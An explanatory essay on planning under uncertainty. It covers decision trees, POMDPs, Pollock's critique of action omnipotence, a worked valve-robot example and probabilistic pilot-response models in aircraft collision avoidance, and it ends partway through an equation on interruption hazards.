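# Planning under partial observability with a fallible causal model and interruptible actions

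## The planning problem, and what ordinary decision analysis takes for granted

Planning under uncertainty means choosing a course of action without being sure what state the world is in, what the actions will do, or what else will happen in the meantime. A doctor ordering a test before a treatment faces this problem, as does an oil company deciding where to drill, or a robot finding its way around a building with unreliable wheels and a poor camera. Economists, control engineers, operations researchers (who apply mathematics to the running of organisations) and computer scientists have all worked on it. Most of their methods start from the same rule, which is to list what could happen, attach a probability and a value to each possibility, and take the option that comes out best on average.

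Decision analysis is the practice of applying that rule. Over several decades, planning researchers have extended the rule to cases where the planner sees only part of the world, has a faulty model of what its actions cause, or is stopped partway through. How far the rule can be extended depends on what it assumes.

### Expected value and decision trees

The expected value of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability. If an option can lead to outcomes worth v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, and these have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

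EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The values can be sums of money, but decision theorists usually use utility, a numerical scale built so that the option a person prefers always has the higher expected score.

Blythe (1999), in *An Overview of Planning Under Uncertainty*, considers moving house with a set of china. The outcome is worth 10 if all the china arrives whole, 6 if half of it arrives and nothing breaks, −100 if anything breaks, and 0 otherwise. Driving with the china unpacked breaks some of it 30% of the time, so that plan has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23. Packing reduces the risk to 5%, but if the owner can pack only half the china, the plan is worth 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 100 = 0.7, which Blythe rounds to 1. Doing nothing is worth 0, so packing half and driving is the best of the three plans by a small margin.

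Of these plans, only driving with everything unpacked can achieve the full goal, and it does so 70% of the time. A planner that maximised only its chance of reaching the goal would therefore pick the worst option. The textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* gives the more extreme example of someone whose only aim is to minimise the chance of injury in a car accident. That person would never get into a car or walk down a pavement, and would avoid the ground floor of buildings.

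When choices come in sequence, the analyst draws a decision tree. At choice points, the branches are the available acts. At chance points, they are possible events, each with a probability. Each final branch ends in a value. The analyst works backward from these values, taking the average weighted by probability at each chance point and the best value at each choice point. This gives her the value of the whole problem and the best act at every choice point, given what has happened by then. The method can therefore justify a painful medical test that cures nothing, because the result can improve later choices.

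Anyone who fills in such a tree in the usual way makes three assumptions. The first is that the chosen act gets performed. Choosing the branch labelled "close the valve" counts as closing the valve, although a real gripper may jam. The philosopher John Pollock raised this objection to decision theory. The second is that the listed outcomes and their probabilities are right, so that the average is taken over what can really happen. The third is that the plan runs to its end without interruption.

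The mathematics of expected value doesn't require these assumptions. An analyst who knows that grippers jam can add a branch for that to the decision tree, and another for a power cut that stops the work. People make the assumptions by leaving possibilities out of the tree, which makes the assumptions easy to overlook.

### Planners that gave up perfect knowledge

Decision theory ranks plans that someone has already thought of but, as Blythe points out, gives no method for constructing a good one. From the early 1970s, computer scientists had programs such as STRIPS that constructed plans automatically from a description of each action's preconditions and effects. But these programs worked under assumptions that ruled out uncertainty, so there was no range of possible outcomes to average over.

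*Planning for Contingencies* (Pryor and Collins, 1996) lists these "perfect knowledge" assumptions: the planner knows the initial conditions in full, every action has a predictable result, and nothing in the world changes except through the planner's own actions. Such a planner doesn't need sensors. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes much the same position as an assumption of omniscience, and notes that a fixed sequence of steps then does as well as any plan that responds to events.

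Pryor and Collins built a program, Cassandra, that doesn't require a known starting point or predictable actions. Its plans branch, as when a driver plans to take Western Avenue but use Ashland if Western is blocked. For each source of uncertainty that affects the goal, Cassandra builds a course of action for every possible outcome. It then adds an explicit decision step, where whoever carries out the plan picks a branch. The precondition for that step is knowing which outcome has occurred, so the program also plans actions to gather that information. The resulting plans can be cumbersome. If the goal is to spend the money in a locked safe on an evening out, Cassandra must be given all the possible combinations in advance. It writes a separate branch for each, and every branch repeats the same trip to the restaurant and the cinema.

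Cassandra still assumes that nothing changes except through the plan's own actions. It also relies on its user to list every source of uncertainty and all its possible outcomes, and it does not use probabilities.

Researchers disagreed about whether a planner needs probabilities. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) objects that planners without probabilities have no information about which outcomes are more likely, and that dividing facts into known and unknown leaves out degrees of confidence. Someone who is fairly sure of the combination to a lock may sensibly try it before looking it up. Pryor and Collins had already argued that a planner without probabilities can still work where nobody has any, and that an assumed probability may be wrong and make the plan fail. They conceded, though, that probabilities would let a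 planner judge whether a contingency is worth planning for. For a robot with a noisy sensor, the case for probabilities is stronger than the case against, because no number of imperfect readings adds up to certainty and a program that accepts only guaranteed plans will find none.

Other planners of the 1990s did use probabilities, and each supplied part of what a planner with poor information needs. BURIDAN looked for a sequence of actions whose chance of success exceeded a set threshold. C-BURIDAN added observations and branches. DRIPS chose the plan with the highest expected utility but did not branch.

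### The partially observable Markov decision process

A more general model had existed outside artificial intelligence for thirty years. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, studied how to control a process whose state the controller knows only in part. Smallwood and Sondik, in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), treated processes with finitely many states and illustrated the theory with machine maintenance, where the controller never sees the machine's internal condition and must rely on outputs that are only probabilistically related to it. Kaelbling and colleagues brought this work together with AI planning, and the survey by Boutilier and colleagues showed that many planning problems in the AI literature are special cases of this model.

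The model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. To specify one, the modeller writes down:

- a set of states S that the world can be in;
- a set of actions A;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
- rewards R(s, a), the immediate gain (or, if negative, cost) from taking action a in state s;
- a set of observations Ω;
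- observation probabilities O(s′, a, o), the chance of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

The states, actions and transition probabilities make up the planner's causal model, its account of how actions and outside events change the world. The modeller can fold the probability of an outside event into the transition probabilities of every action, so outside events need no separate entry. In Boutilier and colleagues' running example of an office robot, mail arrives with probability 0.2 at any step, whatever the robot does. "Markov" means that the next state must depend only on the present state and action. If a valve's history of corrosion affects what happens next, the state has to include that history.

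Two more numbers determine how the planner adds up its rewards. One is the horizon, the number of steps over which it counts them, and changing it can change the best action. The office robot can fetch mail, which it always delivers, or coffee, which brings three times the reward but which it hands over successfully in only 30% of attempts. It should fetch the mail with two steps left, but the coffee with three (an expected total reward of 2.43 against 2.0), because it then has time for a second try at handing the coffee over.

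The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps from now counts for 5.9. One justification, from economics, is that a reward that arrives early can be invested. Another, which both Boutilier et al. and Kaelbling et al. give, is that the discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total for a process that has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, such as a robot that can break down.

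The planner's task is to find a policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions and observations. Histories grow long, but the planner can keep a belief instead, a probability distribution b over states, where b(s) is the probability that the world is in state s. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic because, if it is computed correctly, the history contains no further information about the current state. The planner needs more than the most probable state, since a robot that is lost should behave differently from one that is confident, even if both have the same best guess.

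After taking action a and observing o, the planner revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum uses the old belief to give the probability that the action leads to s′, over all possible starting states. The factor O(s′, a, o) then weights that probability by how likely the observation is if the action led to s′. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

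Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A robot is equally likely to start on any of those three. A move east works 90% of the time and otherwise takes the robot west, but if a wall blocks the robot, it stays where it is. If the robot moves east and does not see the goal, its belief over the four squares changes from (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333) to (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The robot now has good reason to think it is at the eastern end, even though all its observations have been identical.

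What a belief is worth follows from a recursive equation, of the type that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Vₜ(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) Vₜ₋₁(b′) ]

Here Vₜ(b) is the value of holding belief b with t steps to go, b′ is the belief that results from action a and observation o, and V₀ is zero. For each action, the planner adds the expected immediate reward to the discounted value of the beliefs it may hold afterwards. It then takes the action with the largest total.

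This is the decision tree again, since the analyst also maximises over actions at a choice point and averages over observations at a chance point. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that their "policy trees" are essentially the decision trees of decision theory. Here, though, nobody has to draw the tree, because a short list of probabilities and rewards generates all of it, to any depth. Solving it exactly is practical only for small problems.

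The equation also values actions that gather information in the same way as any other action, because a POMDP has no separate category for them. An action that changes nothing in the world can still have a high value, because the resulting beliefs can help the planner make better choices later.

A POMDP makes none of the perfect-knowledge assumptions of the early planning programs. The starting state can be given as a probability distribution, actions can have several possible results, and the world can change by itself. But it still needs a correct model. Kaelbling and colleagues define the planning problem as finding the best way to behave "given a complete and correct model of the world dynamics" and a reward structure.

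### A robot and two valves

A robot arrives at a machine with two valves, A and B. One of them leaks, and initially each is equally likely to be the leaking one. The robot has a sensor whose readings correctly identify the leaking valve 85% of the time, independently of each other. Each reading has a reward of −1. Closing the leaking valve has a reward of 10, closing the sound one −20, and leaving 0. Closing either valve or leaving ends the job. There is no discounting (γ = 1) and no limit on the number of readings.

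Let p be the robot's belief that A leaks. Closing A is then worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. At the start p is 0.5 and closing is worth −5, so a robot without a sensor should leave. Closing a valve is better than leaving only when the robot's belief that it leaks exceeds two thirds.

Suppose the first reading names A. By Bayes' rule the belief in A becomes

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

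and closing A is worth 5.5. If a second reading also names A, the belief rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745 = 0.970, and closing A is worth 9.09. If the second reading names B instead, the two cancel out and the belief returns to 0.5. All that matters is the difference between the two counts. Seven readings for A and five for B leave the robot exactly as sure as two for A and none for B.

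The candidate plan is to go on reading until one valve leads by two, and then close it. Write E for the value of the plan when the counts are even, and L for its value when one valve leads by one. From even counts, any reading costs 1 and produces a lead of one. From a lead of one, the next reading agrees with the lead with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, which brings the robot to the point where closing is worth 9.09. Otherwise the counts are even again. So

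E = −1 + L

L = −1 + 0.745 × 9.09 + 0.255 × E

The solution is L = 7.41 and E = 6.41, so the job is worth 6.41 to the robot before it takes any readings.

No other choice does better along the way. At even counts, reading (6.41) beats leaving (0) and closing (−5). With a lead of one, reading again (7.41) beats closing (5.5). With a lead of two, closing (9.09) beats taking one more reading and then following the best continuation (8.42). At that point, a single further reading cannot change which valve the robot favours, so it has no value by itself. It could help only by leading to more readings, and that possibility is worth about 0.33, which is less than the reading's cost of 1.

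Comparing different required leads shows the same trade-off from the start of the job:

| Lead required before closing | Average number of readings | Chance of closing the leaking valve | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.850 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 2.68 | 0.970 | 6.41 |
| 3 | 4.24 | 0.995 | 5.60 |

A plan can do better if the number of readings depends on their results. The best plan that fixes the number beforehand takes three readings, follows the majority, and is worth 5.18. Stopping early when the first two readings agree and continuing when the readings conflict adds 1.23.

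The horizon also affects the best plan and its value here. If the robot has time for only one action, it should leave, which has a value of 0. With two actions (a reading and a closing), the value is 4.50. It rises to 4.78 with three actions and 5.92 with four, and approaches 6.41 as the number of actions grows.

A well-known example by Kaelbling and colleagues uses nearly the same numbers. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Listening has a reward of -1 and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door has a reward of +10, and opening the tiger's door has a reward of -100. If the agent starts with no idea where the tiger is, the best plan is again to listen until one side leads by two. Lowering the accuracy of listening to 65% raises the required lead to five. A valve robot with a 65% sensor should instead leave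 at once, which the agent in the tiger problem cannot do.

### Where the assumptions enter the calculation

The formula 10p − 20(1 − p) assumes that the robot performs the act it chooses. The only probability in it is that of the valve leaking, so it leaves out the case where the robot decides to close A, reaches for the handle and fails to turn it. In POMDP terms, the transition from "close A" to "A is closed" has probability 1. The robot is also assumed to get a result whenever it chooses to take a reading. A POMDP allows other transition probabilities, and Boutilier and colleagues say explicitly that an agent in such a model can attempt an action in any state, possibly to no effect. But someone has to know those probabilities and put them in the model.

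Every line of this calculation assumes that the outcomes and probabilities are right. The beliefs, the 0.745, the values for closing and the rule to stop at a lead of two all depend on the sensor accuracy of 0.85. Suppose the sensor names the leaking valve only 65% of the time, while the robot's model still has 85%. The robot follows the same plan, but it takes 3.67 readings on average instead of 2.68, closes the leaking valve 78% of the time instead of 97%, and averages −0.41, which is worse than leaving. It still calculates a value of 6.41, and its belief on closing a valve is still 0.970. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, the belief matches the true probabilities of the states because the planner computes it from a correct model of transitions and observations. Here the model of observations is wrong.

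Multiplying 0.85 by 0.85 also assumes that the readings err independently, but a smear on the lens that spoils one reading may spoil the next in the same way. The list of states may be incomplete too. Bayes' rule divides all the probability between "A leaks" and "B leaks", whatever the robot observes, so if the water is coming from a cracked joint, the robot will still end up nearly certain that a particular valve is leaking.

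The equations for E and L are written as if the plan always runs to its end. Each refers to the other, and the loop ends only when the robot closes a valve. They have no branch for an operator calling the robot away after the first reading, or for the battery running out. But the plan takes 3.68 steps on average, including the closing, and its costs all come before its reward. A robot that has to stop after two readings has incurred a cost of 2 and received no reward. Setting γ below 1 would account for one kind of early ending, a fixed chance at every step that everything stops, regardless of what the robot is doing.

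## How to model an action that may fail

The figure of 9.09 for closing valve A, at a belief of 0.970, leaves out the chance that the robot tries and fails. Philosophers and planning researchers have both worked out how to include it. Their calculations largely agree, but philosophers still argue about what an agent's options are.

### Action omnipotence

Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, uses the term "action omnipotence" for the assumption that agents can perform their acts infallibly. He objects to the rule that a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected value, where "action" means something ordinary like going to the cinema. Suppose a woman would enjoy a film more than an evening at home with a book. She can get to the cinema only by bus, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the drivers are on strike. The expected value of going to the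 film averages only over cases in which she goes, and in all of those the bus is running. The rule therefore recommends the film however likely the strike is, even though the strike matters to her choice.

Pollock's next case involves a single small movement, which addresses the possible objection that the rule applies only to the smallest acts and going to the cinema is a long string of them. Someone offers you $10 for wiggling your left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 for wiggling your right one. Your right finger is paralysed now and may not have recovered by then. If you compare the values of the two wiggles, $100 beats $10, even if recovery is very unlikely.

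An obvious fix is to apply the rule to something the agent cannot fail to do, and deciding is one candidate. But a decision can have effects unrelated to the merits of the act. Pollock imagines that deciding to run for Congress would make his wife angry, although she might be excited once he was actually running. People also may not always be able to decide. An addicted smoker who announces that he has decided to stop may only be saying so. Pollock adds that he often decides to go to the grocery store and then gets distracted all afternoon. This lowers the value of deciding to go, but it seems to him irrelevant to whether he should go. This last point is less convincing, because someone who knows that he gets distracted has a reason to take it into account.

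Trying is a better candidate because it handles the case of the paralysed finger. Trying to wiggle the right finger is worth $100 times the chance of success, so it is the better choice if that chance is above 0.1. But people cannot always try. If Pollock shows you a wooden block, burns it in an incinerator and then asks you to paint it red, nothing you could do would count as trying. You cannot try because you believe the block is gone, and the same would be true if he had only pretended to burn it. An agent may also be unable to try because it lacks the paint or does not know which block to paint. A decision always comes before the act, if only by seconds, so an agent making a decision cannot be certain that it will be able to try when the time comes.

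For Pollock, an action is infallible only if the agent is certain to be able to try it and certain to succeed if it tries. He finds no action that meets both conditions.

### From the value of an act to the value of an attempt

Pollock instead keeps ordinary actions and changes how the agent scores them. He develops his measure by working through simpler ones that fail.

The simplest way to model an action that may fail is to multiply its expected value by the probability of succeeding if one tries. But someone who fails to move a boulder with a pry bar has still used energy and may have pulled a muscle. The formula multiplies the effort and risk of injury by the chance of success, so it treats failed attempts as involving neither.

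The expected value of trying, EV(try A), solves that problem because the average includes failures and their consequences. It still leaves out the possibility that the agent will be unable to try A. In a war game, the opponent may destroy an aircraft before the player can send it to attack, and the player should count that risk against any plan that uses the aircraft.

So the next formula multiplies EV(try A) by the probability that the agent can try. Pollock tests it on an agent who receives $10 whatever she does. Action A would bring her another $10 and is sure to work if she tries it, but there is only a 50% chance that she will be able to try. Action B brings an extra $1 and cannot go wrong. She should clearly choose A, since an even chance of $10 is better than a certain $1. But the formula favours B:

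| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Total if she tries | $20 | $11 |
| Chance that she can try | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total × chance | $10 | $11 |
| Extra over the sure $10 × chance | $5 | $1 |

The formula discounts the $10 that she receives in any case. It should discount only the extra money, because only that depends on her being able to act. A then comes out ahead, $5 to $1.

One more correction concerns what "extra" means. A man with no money has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a single $20 bill in a lottery. He considers the pointless act of holding a $20 bill in his hand and turning it round. He can try this only if he has won, so the expected value of trying is $20, while the expected value of doing nothing is close to zero. The difference of $20 comes entirely from his being able to try. Pollock therefore compares trying with doing nothing in the same circumstances, where the man also has his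 $20, and the difference disappears. The final measure is

EU(A) = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing, given that one can try A)]

Pollock admits that this looks ad hoc, and justifies it by showing that it ranks actions in the same order as the policies "try A if you can". Such a policy has the value

P(can try A) × EV(try A) + P(cannot try A) × EV(do nothing, given that one cannot try A)

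The value of doing nothing in all circumstances splits in the same way. Subtracting it from the value of the policy cancels the "cannot" part and leaves EU(A). In the money example, "try A if you can" is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = $15 and "try B if you can" is worth $11. Doing nothing is worth $10, so the differences are $5 and $1. On Pollock's account, choosing an action means adopting a policy of the form "try A if you can".

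Under these policies, the agent does nothing if A turns out to be impossible, but a planner should also consider what else she could do. The woman who finds no buses running can go home and read her book. Suppose the agent in the money example also has an action C that she can certainly perform and that brings an extra $6. Pollock's measure gives $5 for A and $6 for C, so she picks C. But if she will find out in time whether she can try A, she can plan to try A if possible and otherwise do C. This plan is worth an extra 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = $8. Pollock mentions policies of this form in a footnote and leaves them to other work. A planner that builds branching plans considers them routinely.

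### What the agent chooses between

Pollock reports that practical decision analysts respond to the bus strike by restating the problem as a choice between trying to go to the film and staying at home. They treat the strike as one of the things that can happen after trying, which moves the uncertainty from the act to its consequences. Pollock accepts that analysts can do this, but says they then need a further account of how to choose between ordinary actions, and that trying can also fail.

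The analysts can answer the point about trying by adding another chance node to the decision tree. After "choose the film", the tree first branches on whether the woman can make the attempt and then on how the attempt turns out. Averaging over that tree gives the value of Pollock's "try A if you can". Pollock comes close to agreeing, since he says that if decision theory is abstract mathematics that leaves open what counts as an action, as some theorists hold, then he is proposing a way to fill that gap. Anyone who only needs the value can therefore use either method. Pollock and the analysts still disagree about the root of the tree, where the agent is supposed to be in full control.

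*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz, 2020) gives another reason for leaving success out of the description of an option. Suppose someone is almost sure that he can raise his arms, but slightly suspects that he is paralysed and would hate to be. Raising his arms seems better than leaving them down, because he can raise them only if he is not paralysed, yet raising them does nothing to prevent paralysis. Similarly, an option described as "the robot closes A" would be valued more highly because the description implies that the robot's arm works.

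Schwarz is not satisfied with tryings or decisions as options either. An experienced marksman who allows for the wind chooses among thousands of slightly different ways to hold his rifle. "Deciding to shoot at the target" does not distinguish between them, and he would not recognise a description of them in terms of the forces in his joints. Schwarz borrows his solution from robotics and treats the option as an internal control state, such as a motor command. The agent needs only an arbitrary label for this state and learns from experience what tends to follow it. For example, a robot might expect its "left" command to move it left with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave it where it is. If it learns that the floor is likely to be slippery, it might reduce the 0.8 to 0.5.

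In this proposal, Schwarz still restricts decision theory to agents who can bring about every control state they are considering. He admits that this sets aside awkward cases, such as a demon who strikes a person down just before the person decides to turn left. The restriction matters little for a robot, because if the computer sometimes fails to send a command, the designer can include that failure among the command's possible results.

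The restriction is harder to accept when the agent is a person, because people are often unsure what they will do later. Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, where the agent lacks knowledge, from agentive uncertainty, where she has not yet made up her mind. His example is a woman who has resolved to go to the gym twice a week and wonders whether to buy a 12-month membership. If she controls whether she goes, she can firmly decide to go, and the membership saves money. If she doesn't, she should predict her behaviour as she would a stranger's and, since most beginners give up, pay for each visit. But buying the membership might help her to keep going.

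Hansson finds no rule that gives good advice in every such case. A secret agent who volunteers for a dangerous mission because she has decided never to talk under torture should have predicted whether she would keep that resolve. A woman who expects to be unfaithful if she drinks, and says "what happens, happens", is using a prediction as an excuse. A better formula is unlikely to settle these cases, because the probability it uses depends partly on the person's own attitude. The valve robot doesn't have this problem, because the same program will make its later choices by a known rule. It can therefore maximise over those choices and use probabilities only for the arm, the handle and the leak.

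### Making the attempt the action

In a POMDP, the modeller calls the action "attempt to close A" and puts the possible results into the transition probabilities. The state includes whether the robot can try. If its arm is not free, for example, the attempt changes nothing.

Suppose that the arm is free 90% of the time and that it turns the handle in 80% of attempts. An attempt costs 1 whether or not it works, and the robot is allowed only one. If the arm is not free, there is no attempt and no cost, and the robot leaves with 0. At a belief of 0.970 the possibilities are:

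| What happens | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The arm is not free | 0.10 | 0 |
| The robot tries, and the handle does not turn | 0.18 | −1 |
| The robot tries, and closes A | 0.72 | 8.09 |

The average is 5.65. Pollock's formula gives the same result in two steps. Trying is worth 0.8 × 9.09 − 1 = 6.28, doing nothing is worth 0, and 0.9 × 6.28 = 5.65.

Trying is worth 6.28, because a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. Multiplying the value of a successful attempt, 9.09 − 1 = 8.09, by 0.8 gives 6.48 instead, because it leaves out the expected cost of failed attempts, 0.20. This is the first formula that Pollock rejects. The error is harmless when an attempt costs 1, but when it costs 8 the formula gives 0.88, which favours trying, although trying is worth −0.72.

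The model includes side effects as additional outcomes of an action. If an attempt fails with probability 0.2, and one failed attempt in ten snaps the handle and causes a loss of 50, the value of trying falls by 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 = 1, from 6.28 to 5.28.

The unreliable arm also lowers the value of the whole job. The best rule is still to take readings until one valve leads by two, which takes 2.68 readings on average. But the position the robot then reaches is worth 5.65 instead of 9.09, so the job is worth 2.96 at the start instead of 6.41. If the arm is blocked, the readings are wasted. A robot that could test its arm before taking any readings, and leave if the arm was blocked, would save an average of 2.68 readings in one job out of ten. The test is therefore worth making if its penalty is less than 0.27.

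### Retrying, switching and failures that go unnoticed

If the robot may try more than once, the value depends on whether it can tell that an attempt has failed. In a POMDP the observation probabilities cover this. At one extreme the robot always sees whether the handle has turned, and at the other it learns nothing. Suppose the arm is free, the attempts fail independently of each other, and pushing on a valve that is already closed does no harm. The best plans are then worth:

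| Attempts allowed | Robot sees the result | Robot does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.28 | 6.28 |
| 2 | 7.53 | 6.73 |
| 3 | 7.78 | 6.73 |
| No limit | 7.84 | 6.73 |

If the robot can see the result of its first attempt, it makes a second only after a failure, which adds 0.2 × 6.28 = 1.26. A robot that cannot see the result loses 1 by making the second attempt, whether or not it was needed. That attempt helps only if the first one failed and the second works, which has a probability of 0.16, so it adds 0.16 × 9.09 − 1 = 0.46. A third blind attempt would lose 0.71, so this robot should push twice and leave. With two attempts allowed, being able to look at the handle after the first is worth up to 0.80.

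Attempts often don't fail independently. A handle that didn't turn the first time may be rusted solid. Suppose five handles in six are normal and turn in 95% of attempts, while the sixth is stiff and turns in only 5%. The first attempt still works 80% of the time and is still worth 6.28. But if it fails, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the handle is normal from 0.83 to 0.21, so a second attempt has only a 24% chance of working and is worth 1.16. After two failures the chance is 6%, and a further attempt would lose 0.43.

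Suppose the robot also has a wrench, which turns any handle 60% of the time at a cost of 2, and that it has time for one more attempt after a failure. Using the wrench is worth 0.6 × 9.09 − 2 = 3.46. If failures are independent, the robot should try again by hand, which is worth 6.28. If some handles are stiff, trying again by hand is worth only 1.16, so the robot should switch to the wrench. The overall success rate is 80% in both cases, so it isn't enough to choose between trying again by hand and using the wrench. The modeller also needs to know how often an attempt works after an earlier one has failed.

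### Pilots who respond late or not at all

Aircraft collision avoidance is an engineering example of the same problem. All large transport aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. It cannot fly the aircraft itself, and radar records show that pilots vary a good deal in how quickly and strongly they respond. TCAS predicts the paths of the two aircraft with a deterministic model and handles surprises with a complicated set of hand-written rules.

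Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, working for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tried computing the best advisory from a probabilistic model instead. Their early versions assumed that pilots respond to every alert in a fixed way. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) made the pilot's response time random. After a first advisory, the simulated pilot starts to respond with probability 1/6 at each one-second step. The average delay is five seconds, but about one pilot in six has still not responded after ten chances. If the system then changes the advisory, the pilot responds to the new one with probability 1/4 per step.

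This pilot model has two versions, which differ in what the pilot does when the system changes an advisory he is already following. In the "linear" version, a pilot who doesn't immediately switch to the new advisory stops following any advisory. In the "quadratic" version, he keeps following the old one. The versions are named for how the number of pilot states grows with the number of advisories. The linear version has 13 states and the quadratic version has 49.

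The computer then looks for the advisories with the lowest expected total penalty. A near collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a penalty of 1. Issuing a first alert adds 0.01, and strengthening or reversing it later adds about another 0.01. If we ignore those later penalties, an alert is worth issuing when it reduces the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point.

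The system cannot directly observe whether the pilot is following its advice, so it keeps a belief about this and updates it every second by Bayes' rule from the aircraft's measured vertical speed. In one simulated encounter, the system advised a descent and strengthened the advice two seconds later. The pilot began to respond after another three seconds, and ten seconds after that the belief that he was responding had reached 0.95. The aircraft passed safely. In the same encounter, TCAS gave its first advice six seconds later than the new logic did, and a near collision followed.

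The computed advice also depends on how a pilot responds to a changed instruction, just as the robot's choice between its hand and the wrench depends on why the handle stuck. Suppose both aircraft were in level flight and one pilot is now descending as advised. Under the linear model, the system never issues an advisory to descend faster, because there is a 3/4 chance that the pilot would then ignore all advice. Under the quadratic model, he would at worst continue his current descent, so the stronger advisory is sometimes worth issuing.

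Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested the different logics on half a million simulated encounters, generated from a model based on nine months of radar data. They also varied the simulated pilots, so that each logic met pilots it was not designed for. The near collisions per 100,000 encounters were:

| Simulated pilots | Logic designed for linear pilots | Logic designed for quadratic pilots | Logic designed for deterministic pilots | TCAS |
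|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 5.9 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| Linear | 7.2 | 7.9 | 14.0 | 26.9 |
| Quadratic | 6.5 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 20.6 |

The logic designed for deterministic pilots does well with them, but its near-collision rate is 142% higher with linear pilots. The rate for the logic designed for linear pilots changes much less. Allowing for unreliable pilots also does almost no harm when pilots are reliable, since the gap between 5.9 and 5.8 is well within the sampling error, which averaged about 10% of each estimate. It does lead to more alerts, in 12.9% of encounters instead of 11.5%. TCAS alerted in 47.5%, although it strengthened its advisories less often than the new logics did.

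These results come from simulations of a research prototype, with perfect sensors and an intruding aircraft that has no collision avoidance system. The simulated pilots also respond with the same probabilities in every encounter. Londner and Moss point out in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* that real responses depend on the geometry of the encounter and on how the system has been alerting, and that simulations that ignore this may underestimate the risk of collision. The comparison with TCAS is therefore less certain than the narrower finding that a planner does badly if it wrongly assumes people will follow its instructions.

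The FAA developed this approach into the ACAS X family of systems, which includes ACAS Xa for large aircraft. The FAA's technical standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, and US operating rules accept it as an alternative to TCAS. But nobody had applied for certification by September 2023, according to *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation (Maggard, 2023). FlightGlobal reports that European regulators have since opened their airspace to aircraft that carry ACAS Xa. The International Federation of Airworthiness dates that approval to March 2025 and describes ACAS Xa as already replacing TCAS on airliners. If so, the certifications came after September 2023.

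Pressure to adopt the system in the United States grew after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates air accidents, recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026 would have the FAA require ACAS Xa more widely, according to AVweb's *ALERT Act Aviation Safety Bill Introduced in U.S. House*. In November 2026, House and Senate negotiators reached a deal on aviation safety that requires ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that they were still negotiating the deal's provisions on military aircraft.

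## How to model interruptions from outside

So far, the valve robot has failed only because of its own arm. A power cut, closing time or a more urgent call can stop the job even when the arm is working. To include such events in a plan, the modeller needs to know how likely they are and what the robot loses when they happen.

Suppose the arm never fails, but there is a 10% chance of an interruption at every action after the first. The robot still takes readings until one valve leads by two. The value of the job then depends on what each interruption destroys:

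| What the robot loses | Value of the job |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because there are no interruptions | 6.41 |
| The current action, which it must repeat | 6.22 |
| Its record of the readings, so that it starts again from a belief of 0.5 | 5.95 |
| The whole job | 4.52 |

These figures assume that a spoiled reading still costs 1 and that the robot can repeat a spoiled closing at no cost. Losing the record adds little to the cost here because the robot seldom needs more than a few readings, but it adds far more in a long job.

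Modellers also differ in how much they know about the probability of an interruption. Someone with years of maintenance logs can estimate it well, but someone sending a robot into an unfamiliar building may have only a rough idea. For rare events such as fires, there may be no basis for an estimate.

### A known hazard works like a discount

The hazard is the probability per step that an interruption occurs. If the hazard is a constant h and an interruption ends the job with no further reward, the hazard has the same effect as a discount factor of γ = 1 − h. A reward r that is t steps ahead has an expected value of (1 − h)ᵗr, because the robot's chance of getting that far is (1 − h)ᵗ.

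Any method that can handle a discount factor can therefore also handle a known hazard. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) points out that programmers who choose γ for convenience, for example to make a calculation converge faster, are also choosing a hazard rate. A planner with γ = 0.99 behaves as if there were a 1% chance of everything ending at each step.

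In the valve example, let the hazard apply before every action after the first. The two equations for the plan that requires a lead of two become

E = −1 + (1 − h)L

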